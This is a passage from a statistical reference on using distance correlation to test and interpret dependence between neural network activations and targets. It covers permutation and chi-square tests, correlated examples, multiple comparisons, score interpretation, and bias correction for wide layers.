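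The program needs to centre the two distance matrices only once. Shuffling the targets reorders the rows and columns of B and leaves both distance variances unchanged, so each shuffle requires only a new sum ΣAB. The rows and columns must be reordered in the same way. Josse and Holmes warn that shuffling the individual entries of a distance matrix is a different procedure, with far more possible arrangements. Most of those arrangements could not come from reordering the examples.

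### A faster test

A thousand shuffles of 20,000 examples require 400 billion products. *The Chi-Square Test of Distance Correlation* (Shen, Panda and Vogelstein, 2019) replaces the shuffles with a fixed formula. It uses the bias-corrected score R*, which estimates R² and averages about zero when the variables are independent. The p-value is the probability that a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom, minus 1, exceeds n × R*. At the 5% level, the test rejects independence if n × R* is above 2.84, so for 200 flats R* must exceed 0.0142.

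In large samples of independent data, n × R* behaves like a weighted sum of terms, each of which is a squared standard normal variable minus 1. The weights depend on the data, so no single formula is exact. The chi-square test uses the case with only one term, which has the heaviest upper tail at the usual significance levels, so the test is conservative. In simulations, its false-positive rate at the 5% level was between 2 and 5%.

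Shen and colleagues recommend the chi-square test for at least 20 examples and a significance level of 0.05 or lower. They compared it with a permutation test on 318 protein measurements from cancer patients and healthy people. The chi-square test took 0.32 seconds, while the permutation test took 150. It matched 92% of the permutation test's positive results and 98% of its negative ones. An older t-test, designed for very wide vectors, was as fast as the chi-square test but produced many more false positives. For a single important result, the permutation test is still the better choice, provided that the code includes the added 1s. The algorithm in the paper's appendix omits them.

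### What a large or small p-value leaves open

The p-value can be large even when the targets are an exact function of the activations, as they are in the five-point parabola. Of the 120 possible orderings of the targets, 92 score at least as high as the true one, so the p-value is 0.77 (calculated for this reference; the full list of orderings already includes the true one, so the formula needs no added 1s). This doesn't show that x and x² are independent, because five examples are too few to detect the dependence. The population R² for a parabola is about 0.24, and n × 0.24 exceeds 2.84 at about 12 examples, so a few dozen would normally be enough.

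A weaker relationship takes more examples to detect, and even a strong one can be hard to detect in a wide layer. To find out what the test could have detected, an analyst can keep the real activations, construct an artificial target that depends on them to a known degree, and count how often the test rejects independence at the same sample size. If the test usually misses an artificial relationship strong enough to matter, a large p-value for the real target is uninformative.

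With many examples, a tiny p-value can accompany a negligible relationship. At 50,000 examples, the chi-square test rejects independence once R* exceeds 0.00006, which corresponds to an R of less than 0.01. The p-value also doesn't describe the shape of the relationship. Josse and Holmes suggest also running a test based on the RV coefficient, which is R² computed with squared distances and detects only linear relationships. If both tests reject, some of the relationship is probably linear. If only the distance correlation test rejects, the relationship is probably nonlinear.

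### When the target is the network's own output

As the flat-pricing network showed, a layer that fully determines the network's output can be independent of it only if the output is constant. Because the output is a function of the layer, independence from the layer would make the output independent of itself. The probability that the output falls in any given set would then equal its own square, so every such probability would be 0 or 1, which is true only of a constant output.

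A permutation test is therefore unnecessary for showing that a layer and the network's own output are dependent. A large p-value means only that the sample was too small or the distances were unsuitable. The exceptions are again networks with a route around the layer or a partly random output.

When the test compares activations with ground truth, it could come out either way, because training may have failed or the layer may have discarded the relevant information. Rejecting independence is still a modest result, because the test can't distinguish what the network learned from what it passed along from the input. A layer with random weights usually preserves much of its input, so if the input carries information about the target, the layer's activations will usually depend on the target too.

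### When every unit scores zero

If a whole layer is independent of the target, so is each of its units. The reverse doesn't hold, as the product of two ±1 units showed in the first section. Programmers know this relationship as XOR, or "exclusive or": the target has one value when the units agree and the other when they differ. The four combinations are equally likely, so the population score needs only a small table. Take an example with activation (+1, +1) and target +1, and compare it with each of the four kinds of example it could be paired with:

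| Other activation | Other target | Activation distance | Centred | Target distance | Centred | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | +1 | 0 | −1.71 | 0 | −1 | 1.71 |
| (+1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 0.29 | 2 | 1 | 0.29 |
| (−1, +1) | −1 | 2 | 0.29 | 2 | 1 | 0.29 |
| (−1, −1) | +1 | 2.83 | 1.12 | 0 | −1 | −1.12 |

The products average 0.293, and by symmetry the other three starting points give the same result. The squared distance variances are 1.086 for the activations and 1 for the target, so R² = 0.293 / √1.086 ≈ 0.281 and R ≈ 0.53 (calculated for this reference). For the first unit alone, the centred distances are −1, −1, 1 and 1, and the products are 1, −1, 1 and −1. These average zero, so R is exactly zero, as it is for the second unit alone.

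The characteristic functions lead to the same result. For the pair of units and the target, the difference inside the integral has size |sin t₁ × sin t₂ × sin s|, where t₁ and t₂ are the frequencies for the two units (derived for this reference). Ignoring a unit is equivalent to setting its frequency to zero, which makes the difference zero.

XOR also shows why the choice of distance matters. With city-block distance, the four activation distances are 0, 2, 2 and 4, the centred values are −2, 0, 0 and 2, and the products cancel, so the score is zero even though the two units completely determine the target. Cosine distance also gives zero.

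Real networks may well contain such combinations. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) cites growing evidence that networks encode features across many neurons, and proposes a way to measure the joint influence of each subset on an output. Checking every subset soon becomes impractical, since a layer of 4,096 units has more than 8 million pairs alone. Larger subsets can matter too. If the target is the product of three ±1 units, every unit and every pair scores zero, while the three together score 0.35 (calculated for this reference). A test of the whole activation vector covers all subsets at once, although the drop from 0.53 for two units to 0.35 for three suggests that the score falls as more units are involved.

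### When examples resemble one another

The permutation test assumes that every pairing is equally likely under independence. Overlapping windows of a time series break this assumption. If each window of 20 values starts one step after the last, neighbouring windows share 19 values, and both the activations and the targets change slowly from row to row. Two slowly changing series often rise and fall together by chance. Shuffling one of them destroys its slow changes, so the shuffled scores are too low and the unshuffled score looks unusually high.

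Tokens from the same text cause the same problem. As an extreme case, suppose 200 texts have 100 tokens each, and one unit has the same value at every token of a text. The target also has one value per text and is independent of the unit. Repeating every row 100 times doesn't change R_n, so if both variables are normally distributed, R_n² still averages about 3.2/200, or 0.016. Shuffling all 20,000 rows separately breaks up the repeats, and the shuffled values of R_n² average about 0.00016 (calculated for this reference). The unshuffled score will nearly always exceed every shuffled one, so the test will show strong evidence for a relationship that doesn't exist. The chi-square test also fails, because it multiplies R* by 20,000 when there are only 200 independent examples.

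For texts, the remedy is to shuffle whole documents. If each document has one target, all its tokens should receive the same new target. If each token has its own target, the document's sequence of targets should move as a unit, which is easiest when documents are the same length. Reducing each document to one vector before scoring is simpler still. Shuffling documents requires a reasonable number of them. Four documents have only 24 orderings, so no p-value can be below 0.04, however many tokens the documents contain.

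For a single long series, Mehta, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Independence Testing for Multivariate Time Series*, cut the series into blocks of consecutive time steps and shuffle the blocks, which preserves the similarity between neighbouring values inside each block. The blocks must be much longer than the span over which values in the series remain similar. With overlapping windows of 20 values, blocks of five would be far too short. Longer blocks preserve more of the similarity but allow fewer orderings. The joins between blocks still disrupt the similarity slightly, so the p-value is approximate.

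Another method slides the whole series along and moves the values that fall off the end back to the beginning. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes this as a permutation test restricted to circular shifts. Mehta and colleagues describe a version that uses only shifts large enough to make the dependence between the two series negligible. A series of 1,000 steps with shifts from 100 to 900 provides 801 comparisons. Both blocks and shifts require the series to behave the same way throughout. If activations and targets both drift upwards, neither method will give a reliable p-value. The analyst should remove the drift first or collect several separate series.

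*Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) studied permutation tests for correlation between a series and its own past. These tests control false positives exactly if the observations are independent and identically distributed. If the observations are uncorrelated but not independent, or dependent in some other way, a test can have a large probability of indicating a positive correlation when the true correlation is negative.

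### Testing many layers

An analyst who tests all 32 layers of a network at the 5% level has up to an 81% chance of at least one false positive if no layer depends on the target and the tests are independent. The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. A layer then passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. The smallest possible p-value with m shuffles is 1/(1 + m), so no layer can pass with fewer than 639 shuffles.

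Holm's method gives the same protection and rejects at least as often. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Neighbouring layers usually have similar activations, but neither method takes this into account, so both can be stricter than necessary.

To use that similarity, the analyst can apply the same random order of targets to every layer, record the highest of the 32 scores, and repeat this many times. The analyst then compares each layer's true score with these maxima, using the same formula for the p-value. Layers of different widths have different null levels, so the scores must first be put on a common scale, for example by subtracting each layer's average shuffled score and dividing by the standard deviation of its shuffled scores.

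If units are tested one at a time, about 205 of 4,096 units that are independent of the target will appear dependent at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction would require at least 81,919 shuffles per unit, so the chi-square test is attractive because it needs none, especially with the fast algorithms for single numbers. Mehta and colleagues note that checking every time lag up to M steps in both directions takes 2M + 1 tests, and they combine the lags into one statistic to avoid the correction. The number of tests should also include every pooling method, target and choice of scaling that the analyst tried, even those left out of the final report.

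## How to read a score between zero and one

A permutation test can show that activations and targets are dependent, but its p-value shrinks as the sample grows, so it doesn't measure how strong the dependence is. Geenens and Lafaye de Micheaux treat testing and measuring as separate tasks with conflicting demands (*The Hellinger correlation*, 2018). A test statistic should become large as soon as there is any dependence, while a measure should stay low if the dependence is weak. Distance correlation serves both purposes. Its value describes how closely one set of pairwise distances matches another, which is narrower than the strength of dependence many people take it to be.

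### Where the bounds come from

The upper limit of 1 follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For two lists of numbers, the sum of the products of matching entries can't exceed the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. The n² entries of the double-centred matrix A form one list and those of B the other, so:

ΣAB ≤ √(ΣA² × ΣB²)

R_n² is the left side divided by the right side, so it can't exceed 1. For the five-point parabola, the two sides are 11.2 and 42.1, which gives the 0.266 found earlier. R_n² is also the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors with n² components, so even an R_n of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees.

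The score can't be negative because ΣAB/n² equals an integral of squared differences between characteristic functions. Cauchy–Schwarz alone would allow values down to −1. The bias-corrected R* can't be written as such an integral, so it can fall below zero.

### What a score of 1 requires

The two sides of the inequality are equal only if one list is a multiple of the other, A = εB. Székely and colleagues use this to work out what a score of one means. Undoing the double-centring gives a_kl = ε b_kl + d_k + d_l, where each example has its own constant d. An example's distance to itself is zero in both matrices, so every d is zero. Every distance between activations is then the same multiple of the matching distance between targets, so one set of points is a shifted, rescaled and rotated (or reflected) copy of the other.

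A score of 1 is possible even when the activation and output vectors have different numbers of entries, provided that the two samples fit into a common linear space. A layer of 1,000 units can score 1 against a single price, but only if all the activations lie on one straight line, spaced in proportion to the prices. To score 1 against one-hot class labels, a layer must have the same activations for every example of a class, and every pair of classes must be the same distance apart.

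*Explaining the data or explaining a model?* (2020) states that the score is 1 only if the two samples span spaces of equal dimension and one variable is a linear function of the other. These conditions are necessary, but for vectors they are not sufficient. For example, doubling the activation of one of two units is a linear change, but it alters the relative distances between data points and normally brings the score below 1.

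This strict meaning of 1 is one of four axioms for dependence measures that Móri and Székely proposed in 2019, according to *An AUK-based index for measuring and testing the joint dependence* (2020). *Dependence and dependence structures* (2017) reports that distance correlation has been called the "simplest and most appealing" measure that satisfies all four. An older list, by Rényi, required a measure to reach its maximum whenever one variable is a function of the other. Geenens and Lafaye de Micheaux note that only one known measure, maximal correlation, satisfies Rényi's whole list. Maximal correlation is the highest Pearson correlation over all transformations of both variables, and it often equals 1 when there is no obvious strong dependence.

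Distance correlation avoids that problem, but it can take almost any value even when the activations fully determine the target. The table gives population values, calculated for this reference, for a unit x distributed uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Target computed from x | R |
|---|---|
| −ln(1 − x), a curve that always rises | 0.96 |
| 0 or 1, switching once, at 1/2 | 0.89 |
| 0 or 1, switching at 1/4 and 3/4 | 0.44 |
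| 0 or 1, switching at 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 | 0.22 |

With k switches placed this way, R is 0.89/k, so it can be arbitrarily close to zero even though x always determines the target. Noise lowers the score further. With 10,000 points, *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance* reports scores of 0.42 for a thickened parabola, 0.33 for a thickened rippled curve and 0.18 for a thickened circle.

### What leaves the score unchanged

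The score stays the same if you add the same vector to every activation, rotate or reflect all the activations together, or multiply them all by the same nonzero number. Reordering the units also leaves it unchanged, because that is a rotation or reflection. The same holds for the targets, and swapping activations and targets doesn't change the score either.

Multiplying a single unit by a constant changes the score, as does nearly any other invertible linear map. *Notes on the interpretation of dependence measures* (Böttcher, 2020) gives the positions of particles as a case where invariance to rotation and overall scale is natural, because the choice of coordinate axes is arbitrary. Network units differ from particle positions because their relative scales can also be arbitrary. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10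 makes its activations ten times larger without changing the network's output for any input.

In the XOR example, two on/off units jointly determine the target, and together they score 0.53. Multiplying one unit's activations by ten reduces the score to 0.22 (calculated for this reference). As the factor grows, the score approaches that of the enlarged unit alone, which is zero. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have very different scores.

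### The affinely invariant version

One remedy is the whitened version of the score mentioned earlier. Dueck, Edelmann and colleagues (2014), in *The affinely invariant distance correlation*, define it as

R̃(X, Y) = R(Σ_X^(−1/2) X, Σ_Y^(−1/2) Y)

where Σ_X and Σ_Y are the covariance matrices. Enlarging one unit has no effect on R̃. For normally distributed vectors of given lengths, it depends only on the canonical correlations, which are the Pearson correlations between the best-matched weighted sums of the two sets.

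R̃ requires finite variances, and its sample version is defined as zero if either covariance matrix can't be inverted. This happens with the wide layers discussed earlier, and also when even one ReLU unit outputs zero for every input. A sample value of zero therefore may not be evidence of independence.

Whitening also discards information about which directions vary most. Suppose a layer has two normally distributed units and the target is a weighted sum of them. The layer determines the target completely, but Dueck and colleagues calculated that R̃ can't exceed 0.8252, because whitening gives the direction irrelevant to the target as much spread as the relevant one. The limit is lower for wider layers. The ordinary score can come close to 1 if the activations vary mostly along the relevant direction.

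Whitening makes sense for studying what any linear readout could recover, provided there are many more examples than units. The raw distances are more relevant if we want to study the arrangement the network actually uses.

### Reference values from normal data

Pearson's r is familiar to most readers, so it helps to know what distance correlation would be for ordinary linear data. Székely and colleagues derived an exact formula for two normally distributed numbers with correlation r:

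R² = [r arcsin r + √(1 − r²) − r arcsin(r/2) − √(4 − r²) + 1] / (1 + π/3 − √3)

The angles are in radians. The table shows the formula's results and the mutual information, which is the average amount, in bits, by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other (calculated for this reference).

| r | r² | R | R² | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
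| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 2.83 |

For normal data, the distance correlation R lies between about 0.89 × |r| and |r|, where r is the Pearson correlation. The simulations in *Fast Computing for Distance Covariance* are consistent with this range. Normal samples with Pearson correlations of 0.81 and 0.98 had distance correlations of 0.76 and 0.97.

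These values give a rough sense of the scale, but they convert between distance correlation and Pearson correlation only for normally distributed pairs. The thickened parabola's distance correlation of 0.42 matches that of a normal pair with r of about 0.46, although the parabola's Pearson correlation was 0.01. The formula also applies only to pairs of single numbers and to the population value. A wide layer scored on a small sample can reach 0.87 without any dependence.

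There is no good basis for cut-offs between weak, moderate and strong dependence. Böttcher points out that variables are either dependent or independent, and that "strength of dependence" has no general definition. Each measure defines it by giving certain values a set meaning. For distance correlation, zero means independence and one means identical shape, but the values in between have no set meaning of their own.

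### Neither variance explained nor information

The square of Pearson's r is the share of variance in y that the best straight line explains. Distance correlation's R² can't be read this way, even though the two are similar in the table. For the parabola, x explains all of the variance in x², but R² is only 0.24. A low score between a layer and the network's own output therefore doesn't mean that most of the output comes from somewhere else.

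No dependence measure, including distance correlation, can track the share of variance explained for every curve. Kinney and Atwal (2013) prove this in *Equitability, mutual information, and the maximal information coefficient*. Suppose y is x plus noise. For any invertible function h, the same data can be described as h(x) plus a different noise term, whose distribution depends on h(x). The share of variance explained generally differs between the two descriptions, but the measure depends only on x and y, so it has the same value for both. It could match both shares only if it had the same value for all data.

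Distance correlation can change while mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, stays the same. In the examples with a target that switches between 0 and 1, the two values are equally likely and x determines which one occurs, so the mutual information is always exactly 1 bit. But R falls from 0.89 to 0.22 as the number of switches rises from one to four, because the distances between values of x resemble the distances between targets less closely.

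Equal steps in R correspond to different amounts of mutual information. For normal data, an increase from 0.45 to 0.65 adds about 0.3 bits, while the smaller increase from 0.87 to 0.98 adds about 1.6 bits.

### How processing can raise the score

The difference matters most when someone compares layers. Mutual information obeys the data-processing inequality. If layer 2 receives all its input from layer 1, its activations contain no information about the ground truth that layer 1's activations lack, so its mutual information with the ground truth can't exceed layer 1's.

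Distance correlation breaks this rule. On the five points, x scored 0.516 against a target of x², but a next layer that computes x² scores 1. That layer contains less information than x because it discards the sign.

A score can even rise while information about the target disappears. Take the unit x spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a target of 1 if x lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and 0 otherwise. Three possible layers give these results (calculated for this reference):

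| Layer's activation | R with the target | Mutual information with the target |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0.44 | 1 bit |
| distance of x from 0.5 | 0.89 | 1 bit |
| 1 if x is between 0.20 and 0.70, else 0 | 0.80 | 0.53 bits |

The second layer folds the scale in half, which makes the target easy to read from the distances without losing any information about it. The third layer's cut-offs are slightly misplaced, and it gets 10% of the examples wrong. It has lost almost half of the information about the target, but its score is nearly twice that of x.

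Geenens and Lafaye de Micheaux consider the inequality a basic requirement for a dependence measure and list distance correlation among the measures that violate it. They attribute the violation to distance correlation's sensitivity to how each variable is distributed. Replacing values with ranks would remove the effect of stretching a single-number variable, but ranking x would not undo the effect of the fold. Ranking is therefore not sufficient, because Kinney and Atwal show that a measure obeying the inequality must stay the same under every invertible transformation, including those that change the order of the values.

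Whether this is a defect depends on the question. Finding out whether information survives to layer 20 requires a measure that obeys the inequality, or a trained probe that gives evidence about whether the information survives. Distance correlation is useful for finding out whether the network is arranging its activations in the same way as the targets, because it is sensitive to arrangement. A measure that ignored every invertible transformation could not detect a layer that makes two classes easier to separate without losing information.

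The difference between distance correlation and mutual information is clearest when the target is the network's own output. Layers that fully determine the output all have the same mutual information with it, so any real change in distance correlation from one of these layers to another reflects a change in how the activations are arranged.

### Comparing layers, targets and networks

Suppose the score against sale price rises from 0.45 in one layer to 0.65 in the next, and the difference is larger than sampling error and layer width could explain. Distances between activations then match differences in price more closely in the later layer. This doesn't show that the later layer contains more information about price, or that a probe would predict price better from it. If the later layer gets its input only from the earlier one, it can't contain more information. If the score falls instead,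 the distances match less closely. The later layer may have lost information about price, or it may have kept all of it and added variation related to something else.

A fair comparison across layers uses the same examples, target and treatment of each layer, including pooling and scaling. It also uses the same version of the score, since an R* of 0.25 corresponds to an R of about 0.5. Scores from layers of different widths need a correction before they can be compared. If two layers score 0.62 and 0.65, the analyst can recompute both scores on many random halves of the examples. If the difference often changes sign, it is too unstable to interpret. If standardising the units reverses the order of two layers, the report should give both results.

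Comparing scores **across targets** is much harder. A score of 0.6 for price and 0.4 for the presence of a lift doesn't show that the layer carries more information about price, because the two targets have different distributions. Böttcher ran 1,000 simulations comparing the score of two independent normal variables with that of two independent uniform ones. With 100 examples in each sample, the normal pair had the higher uncorrected score 976 times. Bias correction nearly removes this effect for independent data, but scores for dependent data still vary with the distributions. It is safer to track each target's score through the layers and compare where the scores rise or fall. Converting single-number targets to ranks at least gives them the same distribution if there are no ties.

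Böttcher recommends relying on p-values when the variables are vectors, because only p-values always have a clear meaning. This is good advice for deciding whether there is dependence, but it doesn't help to rank layers, because with several thousand examples every layer may have the smallest p-value that the number of shuffles allows. Distance correlation scores can still describe differences in arrangement between layers if the target, examples and processing stay the same.

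Scores from different networks may not be comparable even when the target and examples are the same. The ReLU example shows that rescaling one unit can change a network's score without changing its behaviour, and training may settle on different scales in different runs. To show that one architecture scores higher than another, a study should train several copies of each and find larger differences between architectures than between copies. The result should also hold for both raw and standardised units. If it does, the activations of the higher-scoring architecture are arranged more like the targets. This does not establish that the architecture makes better predictions, which its error on new examples would measure directly.

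## Correcting scores inflated by wide layers and small samples

Even when activations and targets are independent, the sample score R_n is above zero. This null level depends on the number of examples and the layer width, and can range from negligible to almost 1. A layer can therefore score higher than another just because it is wider.

### Where the excess comes from

For independent samples, Székely and Rizzo give the average squared distance covariance as

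E[V_n²] = (n − 1)αβ / n²

where α is the average distance between the activations of two independently drawn examples, and β is the same average for the targets. The population value is zero, so all of this is bias. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

As in the five-point example, the bias comes from the zeros on the diagonals of the two distance matrices. After double-centring, an activation entry for two different examples averages α/n, while a diagonal entry averages α/n − α, which is much further from zero. The same is true of the target entries, with β in place of α. If the activations and targets are independent, the average product of two matching entries is the product of their averages. On average, the n diagonal products therefore sum to αβ(n − 1)²/n, and the off-diagonal products sum to αβ(n − 1)/n. For 200 flats, the diagonal products make up 99.5% of the total (derived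 for this reference).

*Approximating the Null Distribution of Generalized Distance Covariance* (Edelmann, 2026) gives an unbiased estimate of the null level that can be computed from the sample itself. It simplifies to the overall mean of the activation distances times the overall mean of the target distances, divided by n − 1. This is exactly the average of V_n² over all orderings of the targets (derived for this reference). Dividing it by the square root of the product of the two squared distance variances gives the average shuffled R_n² without any shuffling. For the five-point parabola, the estimate is 1.6 × 1.76 / 4 = 0.704. Dividing by 1.683 gives 0.42, the same figure obtained earlier from the 120 orderings.

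### Why width pushes the score towards 1

In a wide layer, all examples are nearly the same distance apart. The squared distance between two activations is a sum with one term per unit, and if the units are independent with equal variance, the sum varies little relative to its size. For a single normally distributed unit with a standard deviation of 1, distances average 1.13 with a standard deviation of 0.85. For 1,024 such units, they average 45.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0 (calculated for this reference). The zeros on the diagonal of the distance matrix then differ from the other entries far more than those entries differ from each other.

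If both the activations and the targets are very wide, the points in each sample become nearly equidistant from one another. The two distance matrices are then nearly proportional, so the score approaches 1. Székely and Rizzo proved that for two independent vectors, each with independent, identically distributed coordinates of finite variance, R_n tends to 1 as both dimensions grow and the sample size stays fixed.

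They illustrated this with 30 examples of independent vectors whose coordinates were uniform between 0 and 1. Each row of the table is one random sample. The last column gives typical values, calculated for this reference from the paper's formulas.

| Dimension of both vectors | R_n as printed | R* | Typical R_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.025 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.037 | 0.71 |
| 64 | 0.97 | −0.111 | 0.95 |
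| 1,024 | 0.998 | 0.054 | 0.997 |

The printed scores are higher than the typical ones, and at dimension 64 the gap is too large to be chance. Székely and Rizzo label the column R_n in the heading but R_n² in the text, and reading it as R_n² would make the gap larger. The column may contain another root of the score. In either version, unrelated data score almost 1, while the corrected coefficient R* stays near zero. With 30 examples, R* has a standard deviation of about 0.05 under independence, so even −0.111 isn't very surprising.

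### The null level for a single-number target

A network that estimates prices has a wide layer but a one-dimensional target, so the theorem about both dimensions growing doesn't apply. The next table gives approximate null levels of R_n, calculated for this reference from Székely and Rizzo's formulas for normally distributed data with independent units of equal variance.

| Layer width | Target | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
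|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | one number | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 64 | one number | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | one number | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 numbers | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.54 |

With a single-number target, the null level stops rising once the layer is wide enough, levelling off at about 0.42, 0.24 and 0.13 for the three sample sizes. The inflation is much worse when the target is also wide, as with a full vector of logits or another layer. The null level is then above 0.5 even with 10,000 examples.

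Real units are correlated and differ in scale, so a real layer usually has a lower null level than its width suggests. For roughly normal activations, the null level depends on the layer's effective width, which is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along the layer's principal directions (derived for this reference). This equals the actual width when all units are independent and equally variable. If one of 1,024 independent units has a standard deviation of 30 and the rest have 1, the effective width is about 4.6, and the null level is roughly that of a layer with five such units. Standardising the units would raise the null level to that of a full 1,024-unit layer, so raw and standardised scores need separate null levels.

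### U-centring and the corrected score

Leaving the diagonal out of the sum is not enough, because the ordinary row and column means also include the zeros. Székely and Rizzo (2014), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, changed the centring as well. Their method, called U-centring, sets the diagonal to zero and replaces every other entry with

Ã_ij = a_ij − (sum of row i)/(n − 2) − (sum of column j)/(n − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((n − 1)(n − 2))

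The target distances b_ij give B̃_ij in the same way. The rest of the calculation resembles the original one:

V*(x, y) = Σ Ã_ij B̃_ij / (n(n − 3)), summed over all i ≠ j

R* = V*(x, y) / √(V*(x, x) × V*(y, y))

R* is defined as zero if its denominator is zero. The method requires at least four examples. V* is an unbiased estimate of the squared population distance covariance, so its average over repeated samples equals the true value at any layer width.

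Adding the same constant to every distance between different examples changes the ordinary double-centred matrix but not the U-centred one. U-centring therefore removes the shared constant that makes up most of each distance in a wide layer. Székely and Rizzo (2013) introduced R* with a different centring that kept a nonzero diagonal and then subtracted a correction for it. The 2014 version is easier to program.

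R* averages zero for independent data but varies from sample to sample, so it must sometimes be negative. R_n² is never negative, so its average for independent data is above zero unless every sample scores exactly zero. A negative R* means only that the two sets of distances agree less in this sample than they would on average for independent data, not that the relationship is inverse.

### The parabola again

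For the five examples with activations (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) and targets (4, 1, 0, 1, 4), U-centring gives these values (calculated for this reference):

| Pair | Ã | B̃ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | −1.33 | 1 | −1.33 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1 and 5 | 0.67 | −3 | −2.00 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 and 4 | 0.67 | −1 | −0.67 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
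| 3 and 4 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 and 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | −1.33 | 1 | −1.33 |

The products add up to −4. Each pair occurs twice in the matrix, so V*(x, y) = −8/10 = −0.8. The same calculation gives 1.07 for V*(x, x) and 3.6 for V*(y, y), so R* = −0.8 / √(1.07 × 3.6) ≈ −0.41. The uncorrected R_n was 0.516. Half of the negative total comes from examples 1 and 5, whose activations are as far apart as possible even though their targets are identical.

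Neither number says anything useful about the parabola, whose population R² is about 0.24. With five examples, R* can land almost anywhere.

### R* is on the scale of R²

R* estimates R², so it should be compared with R_n², not R_n. If R* is positive, √R* can be compared with R_n. Replacing negative R* values with zero before averaging scores would bring back some of the upward bias.

The diagonal inflates the distance covariance and the two distance variances in the denominator, and R* corrects all three. So subtracting the null level from R_n² does not give R*. For the parabola, the subtraction gives 0.27 − 0.42 = −0.15, while R* is −0.41.

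R* also assumes that the examples are independent. In the earlier case of 200 texts with 100 identical rows each, U-centring removes the zero distance between each token and itself, but not the zeros between different tokens of the same text. R* therefore averages about 0.016 instead of zero (calculated for this reference).

### The t-test

Székely and Rizzo also turned R* into a test that requires no shuffling. With ν = n(n − 3)/2, the test statistic is

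T = √(ν − 1) × R* / √(1 − R*²)

Under independence, T approximately follows Student's t distribution with ν − 1 degrees of freedom, which is close to a standard normal distribution when there are about ten or more examples. Only large positive values of T count as evidence of dependence. For 200 flats, T exceeds the 5% threshold of 1.645 when R* is above about 0.0117, compared with 0.0142 for the chi-square test.

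In one of their examples, two independent vectors of 30 normal coordinates, measured on 30 examples, gave R* = 0.044 and T = 0.88, with a p-value of 0.19. In 1,000 repetitions, the test rejected independence 4.6% of the time at the 5% level and 10.0% at the 10% level.

The theorem behind the test applies when the sample size is fixed at four or more and the dimensions of both vectors grow without limit. The coordinates of each vector must be independent and identically distributed with finite variance, or at least exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Székely and Rizzo note that weaker conditions suffice if sums of squared coordinates obey the usual limit theorems. The R documentation, *Distance correlation t-test of multivariate independence for high dimension*, describes the test as intended for dimensions close to or larger than the sample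 size.

This theorem doesn't cover a wide layer scored against a price, because the price has one dimension however wide the layer becomes. The dcor software gives no warning, since it computes T from R* and n alone. When both variables are single numbers, the t-test gives too many false positives. Shen and colleagues found a rate of about 7% at the 5% level, and the excess is much worse at stricter levels. For two independent yes-or-no variables, n × R* is distributed like a chi-square variable minus 1 in large samples, so a t-test at the 0.1% level would give false positives about 2% of the time, 20 times the intended rate (calculated for this reference). An analyst who tests many single units with a Bonferroni correction would run into this error.

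### Other combinations of width and sample size

Gao, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Asymptotic Distributions of High-Dimensional Distance Correlation Inference*, filled much of the gap. They proved that, under independence,

√(n(n − 1)/2) × R*

approaches a standard normal distribution when the sample size grows and the sum of the two dimensions grows. The sample size and the dimensions can grow at any rates relative to each other, and one dimension can stay fixed. An earlier result required both dimensions to grow, and to grow faster than the sample. The new theorem therefore covers a wide layer with a single-number target, and the same limit holds for T.

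The approximation improves with width. In simulations with 100 examples and correlated normal coordinates, the largest gap between the statistic's density and the normal curve fell from 0.096 with 10 coordinates per vector to 0.018 with 500.

The theorem still has conditions that a real layer may not meet. The vectors need finite moments somewhat above the fourth, and their coordinates can't be too strongly dependent. In one version, each coordinate depends only on others within m positions of it, and m must grow more slowly than the cube root of the width. This version is hard to apply to network units because they have no natural order. For normally distributed activations, one of the general conditions amounts to requiring that no small set of directions dominates the layer's variance (derived for this reference). The layer with one unit at a standard deviation of 30 fails that condition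 badly. Although it has 1,024 units, it behaves almost like a single variable here, so the t-test would again reject too often.

This makes the t-test a poor default for activations. A permutation test does not depend on the shape of the layer, and the chi-square test is usually conservative. Edelmann checked the chi-square test on 10 million simulated datasets per setting, each containing two independent normal variables. With 50 to 500 examples, its false-positive rate at the 5% level was 4.6% to 5.0%. The rate was 5.6% with 20 examples and 7.2% with 10, so very small samples need a permutation test. At the 0.05% level, with at least 50 examples, the false-positive rate was less than half the nominal rate.

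For such strict significance levels, Edelmann proposes estimating the null distribution from the eigenvalues of the two double-centred matrices. In the same simulations, with 500 examples, this method produced false positives at 0.97 times the intended rate at the 0.05% level. For 32,000 examples, it took more than three hours with all the eigenvalues and just under three minutes with only the first 100. Edelmann advises against the method for samples of 50 or fewer, where permutation is exact and fast.

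### The same inflation in other comparisons of networks

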